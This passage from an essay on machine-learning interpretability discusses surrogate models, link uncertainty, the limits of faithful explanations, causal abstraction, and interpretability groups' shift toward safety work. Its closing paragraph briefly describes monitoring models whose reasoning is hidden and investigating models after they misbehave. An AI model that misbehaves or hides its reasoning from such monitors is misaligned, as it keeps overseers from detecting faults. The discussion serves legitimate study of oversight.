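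The comparison with the ideal gas law is a good one, but we often can't tell when a surrogate will fail. Chemists can say when the gas law fails, because they have van der Waals's equation and the law's error grows smoothly as the gas gets denser. The error of "output = *x*" is zero for 95% of inputs and as large as it can be for the rest, so good results on nearby inputs don't rule out a complete failure. Users of a surrogate do have one advantage over chemists in that they can compare it with the real network as often as they like. Fleisher's defence is strongest when someone has made that comparison on the kind of inputs that matter.

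Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, prefers to compare the simplest global surrogates, such as short decision trees, with toy models like Schelling's model of segregation. He points out that a toy model and a detailed scientific model both target some part of the world, whereas a surrogate's target is another model, which itself captures mostly correlations. He doesn't think a surrogate can resemble a network in structure. Its value depends on whether it helps its users draw correct inferences about the network and use it well. Only studies of real users can show when a decision tree has grown too large to do this.

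Páez trusts global surrogates more than local methods, partly because local results are unstable. Several local methods give wrong explanations when the same constant is added to all the input data, a common step that doesn't affect a network's performance. Repeating the random sampling can also change the explanation. Other local methods are too vague. When a network that detects pneumonia highlights part of an X-ray, a doctor still has to guess what in that area mattered, and may see what she already expected. Global surrogates can be unstable too, because a small change in the training data can change a split near the top of a decision tree and so alter everything below it. Páez accepts that a simple surrogate may be much less accurate than the network, since its purpose is to give people a basic idea of how the network behaves. That is reasonable for a first impression, but an opponent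 could exploit someone who relied on "output = *x*".

### From the network to the world

Scientists often want to use a network to understand the phenomenon it makes predictions about, such as a disease. Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe her example of a network that classifies moles from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is dangerous, so a pattern the network finds in the photographs could teach them something. When link uncertainty is high, scientists can't tell whether the network's patterns have anything to do with the phenomenon, however well they understand the network.

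Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object to Sullivan's comparison of the network with Schelling's model. Schelling wrote the rule by which his imaginary residents move, so everyone knows what to look for in a real city, but nobody wrote the rule the network uses to classify moles. Räz and Beisbart accept that a network can help people see connections within a subject, but think that explaining a phenomenon takes more. Buijsman and Durán conclude that there is not yet a clear example of scientists obtaining a causal explanation from a predictive network.

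They also quote a criticism of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The system can correctly predict the shape of a single chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, even though in nature the chain would never take that shape by itself or without haem, the iron-containing molecule it holds. AlphaFold learned the results of folding, so it can predict the familiar shape even when the conditions that produce it are missing.

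In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make a general argument from this kind of case. Scientists check whether a network is reliable, meaning that its predictions match the phenomenon, and whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the network. Even perfect results on both checks would not show that the network works the way the phenomenon does, because neither check compares the two structures.

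For example, a network might forecast storms perfectly from barometer readings, and a perfect explanation might show that it relies on the needle. That would not mean that needles cause storms. To learn what does, scientists would need another source, such as a theory of air pressure or an experiment that moves the needle. Oh and Jin therefore treat a faithful explanation as a source of hypotheses at best. Even to count as a plausible hypothesis about the world, it needs support from existing theory or from systems that scientists already understand, or at least a way to test it.

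Oh and Jin's argument is convincing for networks that scientists have tested only against observations. It is less clear for a network that also correctly predicts the results of interventions. Oh and Jin include a phenomenon's "counterfactual organisation", meaning what would happen if things were different, in its structure, and a network that passed many intervention tests would have captured some of it. They could answer that this evidence comes from experiments on the world, which are among the outside sources they ask for. On either reading, the evidence comes from experiments, and a clearer picture of the network can't replace them.

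### More than one account of the same network

Even if we only want to understand the network, several simple accounts may fit equally well. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) note that different methods can give incompatible descriptions of one model. They propose keeping a single surrogate for each model for as long as the model is in use, and revising it as soon as a new output contradicts it, so that it agrees with every recorded output. With the tiny network, the first triggered input would force a correction to "output = *x*". Until then, the wrong surrogate and the right one would fit the record equally well. Müller and colleagues accept this because they follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a good theory need only fit what people can observe. They make no claim about the network's hidden reasoning or about unrecorded outputs.

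Looking inside a network doesn't always yield a single explanation of its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by training networks small enough to search thoroughly on simple logical tasks. They found that several different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could have several interpretations.

New inputs can distinguish between accounts that seemed equally good. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained language models on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal states, for example by grouping similar ones together. The simplified versions matched the originals well on kinds of text seen in training, but less well on kinds left out of it. Climate emulators show the same pattern, but here anyone can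 run the original network on the new inputs.

Causal abstraction, which compares a simple causal model with a detailed one under interventions, should be a stricter test than matching outputs. Researchers propose an algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and a way to read its intermediate steps from the network's internal state. They then copy part of that state from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

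The weak point is how the researcher reads the network's internal state. Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its first layer stores both inputs, and its second layer compares them. A researcher wrongly proposes that the first layer already does the comparison, and she reads its state with the formula "1 if exactly one of the stored numbers is 1". Whenever she changes the state so that her formula gives a different value, the network's output changes to match. Her hypothesis passes every test, although the comparison she attributes to the first layer is done by her formula.

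Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this problem is general. If researchers may use any formula to read a network's internal state, then under mild assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task that the models could not do. Causal abstraction is therefore too permissive without limits on the formulas.

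Most researchers allow only linear formulas, essentially weighted sums. This limit would have exposed the mistake in the example, because no weighted sum can pick out "exactly one". But it assumes that networks store information linearly, so researchers would miss anything stored in a more complicated way. The cholesterol example raised a similar problem of deciding which diets count as ways of changing the total, though there dietitians know which diets people eat.

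### Is a complete account possible?

One proposal is to do without a second model. *Circuit Tracing* needs its features because single neurons seem to have several unrelated jobs. For example, one neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the research company Goodfire, that researchers misread such cases. Almost none of the neurons in that early network's last layer made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to its size or training data, 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret.

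testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarizes related results from Goodfire on language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether these results apply to their unpublished designs.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces, but they would still need a simpler account of how the neurons work together. Engineers fully understood every transistor in the 6502, yet the neuroscientists' methods missed what groups of transistors were for. A large network has far more neurons than the chip has transistors, and there is no designer's diagram to compare them with.

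Two leading research groups have turned to narrower questions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, which produced *Circuit Tracing*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

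Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will catch fewer faults. After a model has misbehaved, investigators also want to know what it was "thinking" at the time. They can sometimes find out without explaining the whole network, just as biologists can explain the rhythm of a frog's egg without modelling every gene. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and it already uses them to monitor its models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
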